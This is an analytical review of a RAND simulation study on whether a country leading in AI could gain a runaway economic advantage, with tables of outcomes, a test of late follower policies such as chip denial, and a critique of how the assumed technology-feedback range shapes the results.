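| Technology feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete (low end), an intelligence explosion in software (high end) |
| Deployment catch-up | 0.09 to 0.36 a year | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware catch-up | 0.10 to 0.37 a year | Building times for chip factories and data centers |
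| Reinvestment | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to a wartime mobilization |
| Learning and adoption | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Strength of the hardware penalty | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

The leader begins with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Until it fades, each of the leader's three gaps grows at a rate drawn from between 0 and 1 a year. At the average rate, the leader is about 13% ahead in each respect after three months and has 2.7 times the other bloc's level after two years. At the maximum rate, it has more than seven times the other bloc's level after two years. The longest head starts are much larger than the ones AI companies have over each other today.

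The simulations combine two speeds of capital adjustment with four head starts, with 500 runs for each of the eight combinations. The table gives the outcomes after 20 years.

| Head start | Capital adjustment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays under 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
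| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about 20% of runs whatever the length of the head start, because the conditions for fading don't depend on it. With 500 runs in each combination, chance alone would produce differences of a few percentage points. But a longer head start makes the leader more likely to reach 100-fold within the 20 years. With fast capital, 45.8% of runs get there after a three-month head start and 62.0% after a two-year one.

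Sytsma's definition of decisive advantage is broad. The leads in the middle group all count as decisive because they keep growing, yet after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The 100-fold column is a better measure of dominance. Lowering that threshold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point, because a ratio that grows faster than exponentially passes from 50 to 100 quickly.

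Technology feedback is positive in 96% of the runs that reach 100-fold, counting both speeds of capital. These runs take about ten years on average. Of the other 82, the reinvestment loop accounts for 80 and the development flywheel for two. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a Substack post that summarizes the report under the same title, gives a median of about 14.5 years for this group and puts the fastest intelligence explosions at about three years.

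A 100-fold gap after ten years means the leader has grown about 58 percentage points a year faster than the follower on average, with most of the difference coming at the end. If the logarithm of the gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 a year, the ratio is on course to quadruple within a year when it reaches 100. Even if the follower's output were stagnant, the leader's would be doubling every six months. The model tracks only ratios, not output, so it does not test whether anyone could build factories that fast.

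### When the follower responds late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. He took the runs in which the ratio had reached 100, restarted them from the point where it was five, changed some of the settings to represent the follower's policy, and checked whether the ratio still reached 100 by year 20.

The simulations tested two policies. Under full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which weakens the leader's research, learning and reinvestment. Under ecosystem containment, the follower limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of runs that no longer reach 100-fold.

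| Follower's policy | With positive technology feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

These results suggest that late action is nearly useless against an intelligence explosion but can work well against a leader that gains by investing. Both findings depend on the size of the simulated policies. Strong denial lowers the technology feedback by 0.06, and that feedback can be as high as 0.50. The policy turns a positive feedback negative only if it was below 0.06, as it is in about one positive draw in eight. A stronger policy might do better, but the model doesn't show how strong a real one would be. It also doesn't explain how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person would restrict the leader's supplies.

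The success against leaders without positive feedback has a different weakness. Those runs take about 14.5 years to reach 100-fold, so a six-year delay is enough to count as avoiding that outcome, even if the gap is still growing. Strong denial delays the runs that still reach 100-fold by almost seven years on average. In many of the other runs, it probably does more than postpone dominance, because 85.5% of all runs in this group end with a gap below 50-fold.

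Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The simulations support this for intelligence explosions. Strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in about 25% of those runs if the follower starts early, but that share drops quickly if it waits until the gap is wider. The evidence is weaker in the other runs, where strong denial works about equally well from any of the earlier starting points. If the follower starts at a fivefold gap in those runs, going from weak to strong denial raises the success rate from 30% to 93%.

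Because the model is linear, a policy changes the growth rate of the gap by the same amount whenever it begins, as long as the same constraints apply. A policy strong enough to make the lead fade will eventually do so even if it starts late. Starting early mainly keeps the gap from reaching 100-fold before the policy takes effect or the 20 years run out. In a real economy, a leader that had already bought up chip factories or occupied scarce land might be much harder to dislodge, so waiting could do more harm than the model implies.

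### What the percentages mean

The table's percentages depend heavily on the range for technology feedback, so they don't show that a country leading in AI has roughly a 50% chance of total economic dominance. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the draws are positive. The lead grows in all of those runs, whatever the other settings are. The choice of range therefore guarantees that at least that share of runs will diverge, even before learning, investment or hardware is taken into account.

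About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have positive technology feedback, and 1,942 of those, or about 78%, reach 100-fold. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so do, or about 5%. The overall figure of 51% is an average of these two rates, weighted by how much of the sampled range has positive feedback, so it reflects the sampling as well as the economics.

If positive feedback has a one-in-five chance, with the same spread of strengths when it happens, a 100-fold gap would occur in about 20% of cases. At even odds, the figure is about 42%. Forethought puts the odds of a software intelligence explosion at roughly even, but its estimate doesn't account for copying between countries, which lowers technology feedback in the RAND model.

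The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. It comes from Forethought's rough estimate that the six-month doubling time of software efficiency might fall to a month or two once AI does all the research. Sytsma uses a fourfold speedup and assumes that half of software progress counts toward technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup as a lasting advantage. These assumptions give a little over 0.5 a year.

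That number is the speed at which the leader would pull away, whereas the model's feedback is how much that speed increases as the gap grows. Using 0.5 as the feedback makes the gap grow by half its own size each year, which matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The leader pulls away 2.3 times as fast as the estimate supports when its technology is ten times as good, and about a tenth as fast when it is only 10% better.

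The small share of runs that reach 100-fold without positive feedback should also be treated with caution. In about 86% of the draws with negative technology feedback, learning and adoption are strong enough for the development flywheel to widen the lead if hardware is plentiful. Sytsma notes that the hardware limit on deployment usually prevents this. If chips and power became abundant, the flywheel could therefore matter much more than it does in these simulations, where only two runs out of 4,000 reach 100-fold this way. But the range of 0 to 1 for learning and adoption isn't based on data, and their actual strength could be far below the range's average.

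Sytsma replies to this kind of criticism that he is looking for patterns that persist across many assumptions, and that the results aren't forecasts. RAND lists the report on its *exploratory modeling* page, which fits that description. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) describes the approach as using computational experiments to reason about very uncertain systems, and notes that people often confuse it with prediction.

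This is a good defense of findings such as the reinvestment loop, which follow from the equations and would appear with other ranges. But it doesn't support every claim he makes. *Decisive Economic Advantage* says that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" and cites the 40% to 60% of runs that reach 100-fold. That share would have been smaller if he had chosen a lower range for technology feedback, so it can't show that the assumptions are ordinary.

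### Catch-up that gets stronger as the gap widens

The simulations leave out trade in goods and services, other countries, and alliances. They also assume that AI can replace people completely. Sytsma also works through a version in which it can't. In that version, he finds that a lead can still compound, but extra AI adds less to output while people still matter to production. Gaps would then take longer to turn into differences in income.

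The simulations also make the simplifying assumption that the follower closes each gap at the same rate, whatever the gap's size. Sytsma notes in a footnote that if catch-up intensified as the gap widened, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite ratio. Copying does intensify as the gap widens in Nelson and Phelps's second model, but the data Benhabib and Spiegel used favored the version in which it doesn't.

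The size of the final gap would depend on how quickly catch-up intensifies. Suppose the logarithmic gap grows at 0.3 a year while it is small, and this rate falls steadily as the gap widens, reaching zero when the leader is 100 times as rich. If catch-up intensified twice as fast, the logarithmic gap would stop growing at half that size, when the leader was 10 times as rich. With equal populations, the leader would then have 91% of combined output instead of 99%.
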